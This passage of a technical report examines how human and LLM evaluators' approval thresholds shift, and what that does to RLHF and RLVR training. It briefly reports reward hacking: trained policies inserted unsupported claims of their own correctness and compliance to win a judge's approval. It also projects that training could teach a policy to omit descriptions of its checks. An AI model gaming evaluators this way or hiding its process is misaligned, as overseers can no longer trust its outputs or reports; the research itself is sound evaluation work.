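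With a KL penalty, the shift also limits how good the policy can get. Suppose half of the policy's outputs are bad at the start and τ is 0.1. If the evaluator keeps the threshold at c = 0, the optimal policy produces about one bad output in 920. If the evaluator keeps adjusting the threshold to maximise accuracy, progress stops at about one bad output in 21 (4.7 percent). Below that share, J is too small to outweigh the KL penalty for moving so far from the starting policy.

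### Searching for rare targets

Psychologists call the human version of this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. The finding is relevant to airport screening and mammography. According to *How one block of trials influences the next*, cancer might be present on 0.5 percent of mammography screening images.

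In these studies, the target corresponds to a bad output, reporting "nothing here" to an approval, and missing a target to a false approval. Researchers call an observer who rarely reports a target "conservative", but in this report's terms that observer is a lenient evaluator.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 effects from 29 publications. Each effect compared a low share of targets (1 to 30 percent) with a medium one (40 to 60 percent). When targets were rare, observers' thresholds shifted towards reporting no target by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift was greater when the gap between the two shares was wider, and the analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

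The true shift may be smaller than reported. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues also found roughly 140 eligible effects but could get usable data for fewer than half.

A bigger sample comes from a computer game in which players screen luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of items from the 30 rarest kinds, which each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

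Not every study finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, and suggests the task may have been too easy. In the model, an easier task also shrinks the effect. With a d′ of 4 instead of 2, the evaluator who maximises accuracy catches 93 percent of bad outputs when 10 percent are bad, and 98 percent when half are.

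A moving threshold is also only part of the explanation. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account that adds a second threshold, for how long people search before giving up. Someone checking a long program for a planted bug must also decide when to stop, and after fifty clean programs may read the next one less thoroughly. If they miss the bug and approve the program, they will seem lenient even though they never saw it.

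### Thresholds that move too little

Thresholds move with the base rate, but not far enough to maximise accuracy. Researchers often describe a threshold by β, the ratio between the heights of the two bell curves at that point. The logarithm of β is c × d′. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) explain that people often adjust β too little to base rates and payoffs, a pattern called "sluggish beta". They cite early laboratory experiments and studies of factory inspection, dental images and military target detection. Koß and colleagues found that the shortfall was larger for payoffs than for base rates.

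The tool search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner fits this pattern. If their observers had a neutral threshold when half of the displays contained a tool, their 7 percent miss rate implies a d′ of about 2.95. When only 1 percent of displays contained a tool, the most accurate threshold would then have missed 53 percent of the tools, but the observers missed 30 percent.

Training feedback mostly benefits when evaluators adjust their thresholds too little. Suppose the evaluator with a d′ of 2 moves the threshold only half as far as would maximize accuracy. When 10 percent of outputs are bad, this evaluator catches 67 percent of them, compared with 46 percent after a full move, and J is 0.61 instead of 0.44. Accuracy drops only from 93 to 91 percent.

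But because people adjust their thresholds too little, raising the penalty for false approvals is also less effective. Suppose people make half of the required adjustment for base rates and a quarter of it for payoffs. When 10 percent of outputs are bad, returning them to the neutral threshold would take a penalty for false approvals 81 times that for false rejections, rather than the nine times that would be enough if they adjusted fully. These fractions are only an illustration, but *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also found that frequency had a stronger effect than rewards when the two worked in opposite directions. Unequal rewards did still help people find rare targets.

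Another approach is to change the mix of good and bad behaviour that evaluators see. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. It also made people report more targets that weren't there, which in training would mean more false rejections.

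Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets among the ordinary trials instead. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls. On some trials, called probes, the researchers inserted a known target and told participants afterwards whether they had been right. Participants then missed fewer rare targets. When there were two possible targets, T and O, the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared in the probes. Eye tracking suggested that the probes changed which shapes people looked at but not their threshold.

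A developer could do the same by slipping known bad answers into the queue and telling evaluators when they miss one. If the results carry over, planted factual errors will help evaluators notice factual errors but not insecure code. The developer may also need to plant many bad answers. If 100 of every 1,000 outputs are bad, restoring an even mix would take 800 more bad ones.

### Categories that widen

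In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that people's judgments shifted in the opposite direction. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours between purple and blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps after the first 200 dots and stayed at 6 percent from the 351st onwards. By the end, this second group was calling some dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The first group's judgments hardly changed.

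Six more studies tested how robust this was:

- In one, 39 students got a clear statement of whether blue dots would become rarer. The effect remained.
- In another, with 91 students, the researchers asked some participants to judge consistently and offered some of those a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The bonus group showed a weaker effect, but it was still there. The instruction alone did not reduce it.
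- Cutting the share of blue dots abruptly, rather than in steps, made no significant difference.
- Making blue dots more common reversed the effect, so that people called fewer dots blue.
- When threatening faces became rare, 48 students began to see more neutral faces as threatening.

The last study is the closest to training feedback. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and press "approve" or "reject" for each of 240 short research proposals. Online raters had already scored the proposals on a seven-point scale, which sorted them into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching but present it as a remedy for itching.

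For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the rest, this share fell to about 4 percent over the last 72 trials. As unethical proposals became rare, the second group became more likely to reject ambiguous ones, while the first group judged them much as before.

Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, because there is no answer key for whether a dot is blue or a proposal is unethical. Their results, like any record of verdicts alone, also can't show whether participants raised their threshold or came to see the proposals differently.

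An extreme version of this evaluator uses the average quality of recent outputs as the threshold. Suppose d′ is 2, so good outputs have a quality of +1 and bad ones −1. When 1 percent of outputs are bad, the average is 0.98. The table compares this evaluator with the other two in this case.

| How the evaluator sets the threshold | c | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs rejected | J | All outputs approved |
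|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To maximise accuracy | −2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.10 | 99.9% |
| Half of that adjustment | −1.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 0.43 | 98% |
| At the average of recent outputs | +0.98 | 98% | 49% | 0.48 | 50% |

The evaluator in the last row gives a clearer signal than the others but rejects half of the good outputs. Such strictness also favours gambles over safe answers, as in the example of the crashing software. It hides progress too, since the approval rate is still 50 percent even though the policy's share of good outputs has risen from 50 to 99 percent. Levari and colleagues suggest that institutions may similarly fail to notice their success in reducing a social problem.

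### Whether evaluators learn if they were right

Whether people become lenient or strict in these experiments appears to depend heavily on whether they get feedback. Participants in the experiments by Levari and colleagues weren't told whether their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of dot task and, according to Caruso and colleagues, found that the category widened without feedback and the low-prevalence effect appeared with it. In the visual searches that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every trial enlarged the usual shift by about one standard deviation.

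Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested this with medical images. They analysed the judgments of 25 novices and 21 medical professionals on whether white blood cells were blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. Each person judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without. In each set, half of the first 120 cells were blast cells, and 20 percent of the rest were.

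With feedback, both novices and professionals became less willing to report a blast cell when these cells became rare, although the professionals' thresholds moved less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed reliably. If a report of a normal cell counts as approval, the average c of participants who started without feedback rose from −0.04 to +0.09 for novices and from −0.37 to −0.31 for professionals. Both changes are towards strictness, but they are small enough to be chance.

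Lyu and colleagues explain that people who usually answer "normal" and usually learn that they were right can conclude that blast cells are rare. Without feedback, they may suspect that they are missing some. People may also try to balance their two kinds of mistake. At a neutral threshold with 10 percent bad outputs, false rejections outnumber false approvals nine to one, so an evaluator who hears about every mistake will hear mostly about being too strict.

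Old feedback can continue to affect judgements. Novices who did the feedback half first began the other half with a c of −0.89, although blast cells were common again, and ended it at −0.91. Knowing the base rate can have the same effect. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which both novices and experts became less willing to report blast cells after the researchers told them the cells were rare.

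Some evaluators of AI outputs get feedback on their verdicts, and others don't. A contractor whose employer checks verdicts against an answer key gets feedback, and so might become more lenient as the model improves. A user who presses thumbs-down on a dull poem never finds out whether that verdict was correct, and might become stricter. These are guesses based on studies of dots, faces and blood cells, and the evidence is weaker for the no-feedback result. That result is robust for colours, but studies of face matching found it only sometimes, and Lyu and colleagues did not find it for cells. A team could use the reference answers described earlier to see which way its own threshold is moving.

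### Feedback that measures improvement

Trainers may also judge a learner against its own past. Earlier researchers noticed that people give less praise as an agent improves, but fatigue could have explained the decline. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017) therefore tested whether people would judge the same step differently depending on the learner's earlier behaviour.

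Paid online participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants first learned whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good". A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (praise).

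The researchers scripted all of the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds it behaved as participants expected. In the third, every dog took the detour, so the first step was the same for everyone.

| The dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The "bad" condition differed significantly from each of the others, but the others did not differ significantly among themselves. So people whose dog had behaved worse tended to praise the same step that everyone else tended to punish.

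MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Q is the total reward expected from taking that action and then behaving as usual. V is the total reward expected from behaving as usual from the start. The advantage is therefore the expected gain or loss from taking this action instead of following the learner's usual behaviour.

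Suppose the shortest path is worth 10 points, the detour 6 and the path through the green squares 0. For a dog that always crosses the green squares, the detour has an advantage of +6. Once the dog takes the detour half the time and crosses the green squares the other half, its average score V is 3 and the detour's advantage is +3. When the dog always takes the detour, the advantage is 0, and for a dog that has mastered the shortest path it is −4. A trainer who gives feedback this way praises the detour while it is an improvement, stops when it becomes routine, and punishes it once the dog has learned the shortest path.

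The experiment fits this account only partly. A dog that always takes the detour does no better or worse than usual by taking it again, so participants in the "alright" condition should have given feedback of about zero. Their mean was −18.3, the harshest of the three conditions. They may have compared the step with the shortest path as well as with the dog's past behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues also report results for only one step in one simple game, and don't give the number of participants.

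### What a moving standard does to the learner

An algorithm can go wrong if it treats such feedback as a fixed reward for each action. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) compares several ways of interpreting feedback. TAMER, an algorithm from 2009, assumes that the trainer has a fixed reward in mind for every action in every situation. It estimates these rewards from the feedback and picks the action with the highest estimate.

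MacGlashan and colleagues built a case in which this fails. They wanted a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying near the ball, then for driving towards the cylinder. When the robot was shown both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once more for staying, it drove forward.

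The single reward was smaller than the earlier bursts. If the estimate for staying had been 10 and the one for driving 5, a new example worth only 1 could pull the estimate for staying below the one for driving. The trainer meant "good, carry on", but the algorithm lowered its estimate for staying.

Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback to change the policy directly. After each action it applies the update

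Δθ = α × f × ∇ ln π(a|s),

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α for the size of the step, f for the feedback, and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gave to the action. The last factor is the direction in θ that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore always strengthens an action, however faint the praise, while negative feedback weakens it and silence changes nothing.

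Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a similar rule but estimate f with a second component, the critic. COACH uses a human as the critic. The rule works if f equals Q on average, and it still works after subtracting any amount that depends on the situation but not on the action. The advantage is Q minus V, and V does not depend on the action, so a trainer can raise their standard as the learner improves without changing the average direction of learning.

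To test COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues trained the robot to perform five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer pressed buttons worth +1, +4 or −1. Because people need time to react, the algorithm applied each press to the action from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. But the trainer had co-written the paper and knew how COACH worked, so the trial doesn't show how COACH would do with ordinary users.

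Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on a policy that gives later rewards too much weight, because it ignores the discount factor that should reduce that weight. They proposed a variant that includes the discount factor and proved that it converges for three kinds of feedback: a reward for each step, a right-or-wrong verdict on each action, and the advantage. The proof assumes that trainers apply their chosen kind of feedback consistently.

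A reward model, like TAMER, treats each verdict as information about a fixed property of the output. That causes trouble if developers pool verdicts from different stages of training. With the evaluator who uses recent average quality as the threshold, an answer of quality 1 gets 84 percent approval early on, when half of the outputs are bad. Later, when 1 percent are bad, a better answer of quality 1.5 gets only 70 percent. If the later answers have a recognisable style, the reward model may learn to score that style lower, and training the policy on that reward model would push it back towards its earlier behaviour.

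An evaluator who maximises accuracy causes the opposite error. A bad answer from the late period gets 90 percent approval, more than the 84 percent a good answer got in the early period. Recording when each verdict was given, and comparing an answer's approval only with the average for the same period, corrects much of the first error. It helps less with the second, because this evaluator approves nearly everything in the late period.

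## AI evaluators that grow stricter or more lenient with the presentation

People's thresholds change with the mix of outputs they see and the feedback they get. If the evaluator is a language model, its threshold can also depend on the surrounding text, such as the wording of the instructions or an account of how someone checked the answer.

### Restaurant recommendations with an account of checking

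The five models that checked restaurant recommendations for Chen and colleagues were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and three models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-Next 80B, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemma 3 27B. They judged 19 tasks built from real Yelp reviews. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville that is affordable and has good food and good service. The evaluator sees

- four candidates with their price tiers: Le Sel, Table 3 and Cafe Fundamental (2 out of 4), and Chateau West (3 out of 4)
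- seven review excerpts, one of which complains about an "$80 substandard meal for two"
- a recommendation, which is either Le Sel (correct) or Chateau West (too expensive).

Chen and colleagues varied only two things, one of which was the account of checking that came with the recommendation. Every evaluator judged each recommendation with no account, with a four-step summary, and with a seven-step walkthrough stating that the restaurant met each criterion. A fourth version added an eighth step to the walkthrough, which claimed that the budget evidence in particular had been re-examined. A template produced all of these accounts, so none was based on actual checking, and for Chateau West the added claim was false.

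The other factor was whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. Without names, an evaluator cannot tell which restaurant served the $80 meal.

The evaluators almost never approved a bad recommendation. The false approval rate was 0.7 percent with no account and zero with the two longest accounts. In 98 percent of correct rejections, the evaluator named the criterion the restaurant failed. The accounts led some evaluators to reject good recommendations, but did not cause the problem many people worry about, which is evaluators approving bad ones.

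| Good recommendations rejected | No names, no account | No names, longest account | Names, no account | Names, longest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The two Claude models' rates changed little without names. One rose from 22 to 30 percent and the other from 26 to 37 percent. Each difference is about two tasks in 19 and could be chance.

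Across all five evaluators, each step towards a longer account raised the odds of a false rejection by an average of 44 percent (95 percent confidence interval 28 to 63 percent). Most of the rise came between the summary and the walkthrough, and the extra claim in the longest version did not raise the odds further. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that claims of checking matter more than length. But the longest account also contains the most claims of checking, so the plateau counts equally against their explanation. An equally long account with no such claims would be a better test.

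Adding restaurant names cut the odds of a false rejection by about two thirds. Without names, there were 592 false rejections, and in about 355 of them (60 percent) the stated reason was that the evaluator couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. With names, that reason disappeared, but false rejections fell by only 250, to 342. Rejections on the grounds that no review confirmed some criterion rose from about 60 to about 170, apparently because some evaluators switched to that objection when the first no longer applied.

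### What the accuracy score hides

The table below pools the five evaluators' verdicts on reviews without names. It uses this text's convention, in which a positive c is strict.

| Account | Accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 61% | 1.4% | 2.42 | +0.94 |
| Summary | 75% | 50% | 1% | 2.25 | +1.12 |
| Walkthrough | 70% | 40% | 0% | 2.66 | +1.59 |
| Walkthrough with extra claim | 70% | 40% | 0% | 2.68 | +1.58 |

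The evaluators' threshold rose, but their d′ did not fall, so they were no worse at telling good recommendations from bad. A developer who saw only the accuracy column might conclude that they were worse and pay for a more capable model, when it might be cheaper to remove the account before the evaluator sees it.

The d′ values in the last two rows are less reliable than they look. None of the 285 bad recommendations in each row was approved, so F is zero and the calculation depends on the usual correction for small samples. With ten times as many verdicts and still no false approvals, the same formula would give a d′ of 3.3 and a c of 1.9. The data therefore show that sensitivity did not collapse, but not that it stayed the same.

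Evidence from less one-sided tasks supports the same conclusion. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured how changes to the prompt affected language models' judgments. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had this ceiling problem, the threshold (c) shifted reliably every time, and d′ only three times. Across all comparisons, changing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16.

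Both measures also assume that the two bell curves have the same width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this for three small models answering trivia questions, using the probability that each model gave to its own answer as the impression. The curve for correct answers was wider than the one for wrong answers in all 42 conditions. The same may be true of models that evaluate others' work, and the confidence ratings that Chen and colleagues collected could help to check this.

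Those confidence ratings would also have helped identify false rejections, at least for some evaluators. Gemma's average confidence was 75.6 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it correctly approved one, so a developer could send its less confident rejections to a person for review. Qwen3-Next averaged 94.4 and 94.9, so its ratings would have been almost no help.

Because the evaluators detected nearly every error, the results don't show how accounts affect the detection of hidden errors. In the Nashville task, the price tier alone is enough to identify the bad recommendation. When evaluators already catch every error, a stricter threshold can only make them reject more good work. If errors were subtle enough to reduce d′ to 1, moving c from 0.94 to 1.59 would cut false approvals from 7.5 to 1.8 percent and correct approvals from 33 to 14 percent. That might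 be worthwhile where a missed error would do serious harm. But a persuasive account might also lower d′ by burying a subtle error among plausible steps. Chen and colleagues name this as a question for further work.

### Strict and lenient instructions

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) deliberately varied the threshold. Their evaluators read records of an AI agent's actions and used a rubric (a written list of criteria) to label each record safe or unsafe. The strict and lenient rubrics covered the same six kinds of harm. Under the strict rubric, any sharing of user data was unsafe unless the user had authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it was unsafe only if there was clear evidence that the user had not authorised the recipient, or that the sharing did significant harm.

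If "safe" counts as approval, switching from the strict to the lenient rubric produced 515 new approvals and one new rejection.

| Evaluator | Verdicts changed by the lenient rubric | Largest effect of an equivalent rewording | Disagreement between identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | none | 6.3% |
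| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.5% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% |

These shifts are large. If an evaluator's impressions across all the cases follow a bell curve, raising the approval rate by 32 percentage points takes a threshold shift of at least 0.8 standard deviations, and raising it by 70.5 points takes at least 2.1. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so fewer decisions would probably change in an ordinary mix.

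The evaluators were following the rubric, so this isn't a fault. The third column is more worrying, because it gives the share of verdicts that changed when the researchers reworded a rubric without changing its meaning, beyond the random disagreement in the last column. Three people had to agree that each rewording was equivalent. DeepSeek's 9.1 percent came from moving exceptions to the front of the rubric.

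In Weng and colleagues' results, the lenient rubric changed at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewording did for the same evaluator. These figures don't support their description of the reactions to real and cosmetic changes as comparable in strength. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, showed no effect of rewording beyond its random disagreement.

Weng and colleagues also added irrelevant notes to the rubric, such as a version number and a review date. The notes changed between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe". Official-looking text without evidence seems to have made evaluators stricter, as with the accounts of checking, although some of these changes may be random disagreement.

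### Sixty evaluators with similar accuracy

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 60 evaluators, made by combining ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Each evaluator marked 600 answers to very hard exam questions as right or wrong, with the correct answer provided. The evaluators' accuracy ranged only from 92.7 to 98.3 percent.

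The kinds of mistakes varied more with the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of an evaluator's mistakes that are false approvals. Leniency was 81.3 percent with a minimal prompt and 52.4 percent with a long prompt containing detailed rules and examples. At the average accuracy of 96.5 percent, an evaluator makes 21 mistakes in 600 verdicts. About 17 of them would be false approvals with the minimal prompt and about 11 with the long prompt, and the rest would be false rejections.

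Leniency in this sense differs from the threshold because it also depends on how many answers are good. If half the answers were good, c would rise modestly, from about −0.32 to −0.02, and J would be 0.93 with either prompt.

The choice of model mattered more. On 124 answers where at least 90 percent of the evaluators agreed, but not all, Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes were all false approvals and GPT-5.5's were all false rejections. A model from the Gemini family had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been biased towards them. The accuracy figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted a verdict as correct whenever at least 90 percent of the evaluators gave it, even if they were all mistaken.

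Lower reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency. That may be true only when the evaluator can compare an answer with a key. *RAR^2* (2026) had a model apply rubrics to open-ended answers, including medical ones, and found that the model agreed with experts more than 15 percent less at low effort than at high effort.

The thresholds in graded ratings can shift too. In a second experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the ten models rate how toxic or how positive sentences were, and converted all ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Changing the scale in the prompt shifted a model's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from a scale from −3 to 3, on which models rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did. The researchers suggest that the models treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale. With that scale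 excluded, the choice of scale made an average difference of only 0.07 points. Defining each score in the prompt also reduced the problem.

### What a policy would learn from these verdicts

None of these three studies trained a policy on the verdicts, but the KL formula gives an idea of what would happen. Suppose a policy recommends restaurants and can choose whether to describe its checks. The reward is approval, and τ is 0.1. Evaluators reject bad recommendations with or without the description, so it affects approval only for good ones.

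When the reviews have no names on them, Qwen3-Next approves 42 percent of good recommendations that have no account and 4 percent of those with the longest account. Training on these approvals would multiply the odds of leaving the account out by e^(0.38/0.1), or about 45. With the Claude models, the factor would be between two and three, if their small shift is real.

Adding names makes the verdicts more accurate but does not weaken the push to leave out the account. With names added, Qwen3-Next approves 75 percent of good recommendations without an account and 35 percent with one, which multiplies the odds of leaving it out by about 55. That habit would hide how the system works. If the policy could add the names itself, training would also strongly favor doing so, which would make its evidence easier to check. For recommendations with the longest account, names raise approval from 4 to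 35 percent, which multiplies the odds of including them by about 22.

Training that removes empty accounts, like the templates in the experiment, would also remove honest descriptions that a human reviewer might need. The policy might also stop checking, depending on how much the checks improve its recommendations. Policies can learn to leave things out. For example, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model that stopped writing any reasoning, but in that case its developers explicitly rewarded the shortest reasoning.

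An agent would learn different habits from the strict and lenient safety rubrics. For example, it might need to give a hotel the user's phone number to complete a booking, when the user has never mentioned the hotel. The agent would earn approval under the strict rubric by asking first, but could send the number straight away under the lenient one.

### Training against different evaluators

Training against an evaluator can also lead a policy to claim more about its answers. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3-32B checked answers to science questions against a list of criteria, and its yes-or-no verdicts added up to the reward. Some policies had first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had been given the criteria. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of these policies' answers for remarks about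 the answer's own correctness, structure, length or compliance with the criteria. One answer to a physics problem got a perfect score and included statements that it was factual, was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria.

Wang and colleagues then had the same evaluator regrade the flagged answers, with an added instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The policy's average score fell by about half, from 0.830 to 0.404.

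This is the opposite of the incentive in the restaurant calculation. One possible reason is that the restaurant evaluators were told to check claims against reviews, while Qwen3-32B was given only the answer and a list of what the answer should contain. The policy's starting point also mattered. Policies that had learned from a larger model's feedback on their own answers, rather than by imitating its answers, made such remarks only 1.7 percent of the time.

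The ideal experiment would train copies of one policy against the same evaluator, using a strict rubric for one copy, a neutral rubric for another and a lenient rubric for a third. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) came close in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, but they tested conservative, neutral and permissive instructions only on a fixed set of answers, to see how often verdicts changed. In their training runs, strictness varied only as a side effect of how they asked for verdicts.

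Two of those changes made evaluators more lenient but had opposite effects on training. One change had the evaluator judge all the criteria at once instead of separately. This made the smaller of the two evaluators more lenient, and the trained policies did better in only six of 16 comparisons. The other change had the evaluator give its verdict before its explanation. This raised approvals of both good and bad answers, but it produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings.

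Leniency alone cannot explain both results. Judging everything at once also reduced accuracy in seven of eight tests and gave more answers identical scores, which left the policy with less to learn from. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight tests. These findings fit the idea that training depends on how well approvals separate good answers from bad, though many of the differences between the policies were small.

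*QUBRIC* (2026) changed only the model that supplied the reward. One evaluator, a version of Claude Sonnet, favoured longer responses, and the policy trained on its verdicts hit the length limit more often. A developer who switches evaluators may therefore unintentionally train a model to write longer responses.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) tested the effect of adding random mistakes to an otherwise reliable check. Wrongly rejecting 10 percent of good answers lowered a small model's average score from 48.4 to 47.8, while wrongly approving 10 percent of bad ones lowered it to 46.8. But an evaluator whose threshold has moved makes most of its mistakes on particular kinds of answer, and a model in training can learn to produce or avoid those kinds.

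## Training on a pass-or-fail check that makes mistakes

In programming and mathematics, developers can often use an automatic check as the evaluator, either running a program against tests or comparing a final answer with a key. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The check's threshold does not drift as a person's does, but the check still makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of them in *Checking the Checkers*. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, such as 1/2 when the key has 0.5. Test suites mostly err by accepting faulty programs, because a few tests rarely catch every bug.

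Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that such mistakes slow training but do not change its end result, as long as J is above zero.

### From verdicts to advantages

Rad and colleagues study a widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, it goes through four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers (eight in their experiment).
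2. The check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm standardises the rewards. It subtracts the group's average from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If three of eight answers pass, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each passing answer then has an advantage of +1.29, and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.77. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

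Let p be the share of bad answers to a prompt. The average reward is q = H − Jp. A good answer earns H on average, which is Jp more than q, and a bad one earns F, which is J(1 − p) less. After division by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)), the gap between the average advantages of good and bad answers is

J/σ(p).

To find how quickly p changes, Rad and colleagues treat the policy as a choice between good and bad, controlled by the log-odds of a bad answer. Each update changes the log-odds in proportion to the advantage gap times p(1 − p), since it needs both kinds of answer to compare. A change in the log-odds then changes p in proportion to p(1 − p), because a policy that is nearly certain barely moves. Together these give

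dp/dt = −η × J/σ(p) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Nothing on the right except J can change sign, so J sets the direction:

- If J is above zero, bad answers die out.
- If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving.
- If J is below zero, bad answers take over.

By this reasoning, training with a check whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one but leads to the same final policy. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". Progress is fastest when about half of the answers are good, as in simpler kinds of reinforcement learning.

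### Corrupting the rewards on purpose

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 others for validation. They treated each problem's test results as correct, then flipped some of the rewards at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

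| J | False approvals (F) | False rejections (1 − H) | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The changes went in the predicted direction, and the gains were roughly proportional to J. With J at 0.7, the gain was 73 percent of the gain with perfect rewards. In the two settings with J at 0.3, it averaged 31 percent.

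The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the equation predicts. The policy should get worse at most about a tenth as fast as it improves with perfect rewards, so it should have lost less than one point in the same number of steps, but it lost 12.6. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers. The training software gave zero reward to any answer that hit the length limit, which may have lowered J further.

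The two settings with a J of 0.3 also differ, partly because of σ(p). When most answers are wrong, a check that makes only false rejections approves very few answers, so σ(p) is small and each approval has a large effect. With 12.8 percent of answers correct, this check's advantage gap is 2.3 times that of the check that makes only false approvals. The measured gain was only 1.8 times as large, perhaps partly because about 73 percent of groups of eight would contain no approval if all problems were equally hard. Once more than half of the answers are correct, the formula favours the check that makes only false approvals.

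### Whether the end point stays the same

The experiment supports the claim about direction better than the claim about the end point. When training stopped, the noisy runs with a positive J were still two to six points behind, and Rad and colleagues say their runs were too short to show where performance would end up.

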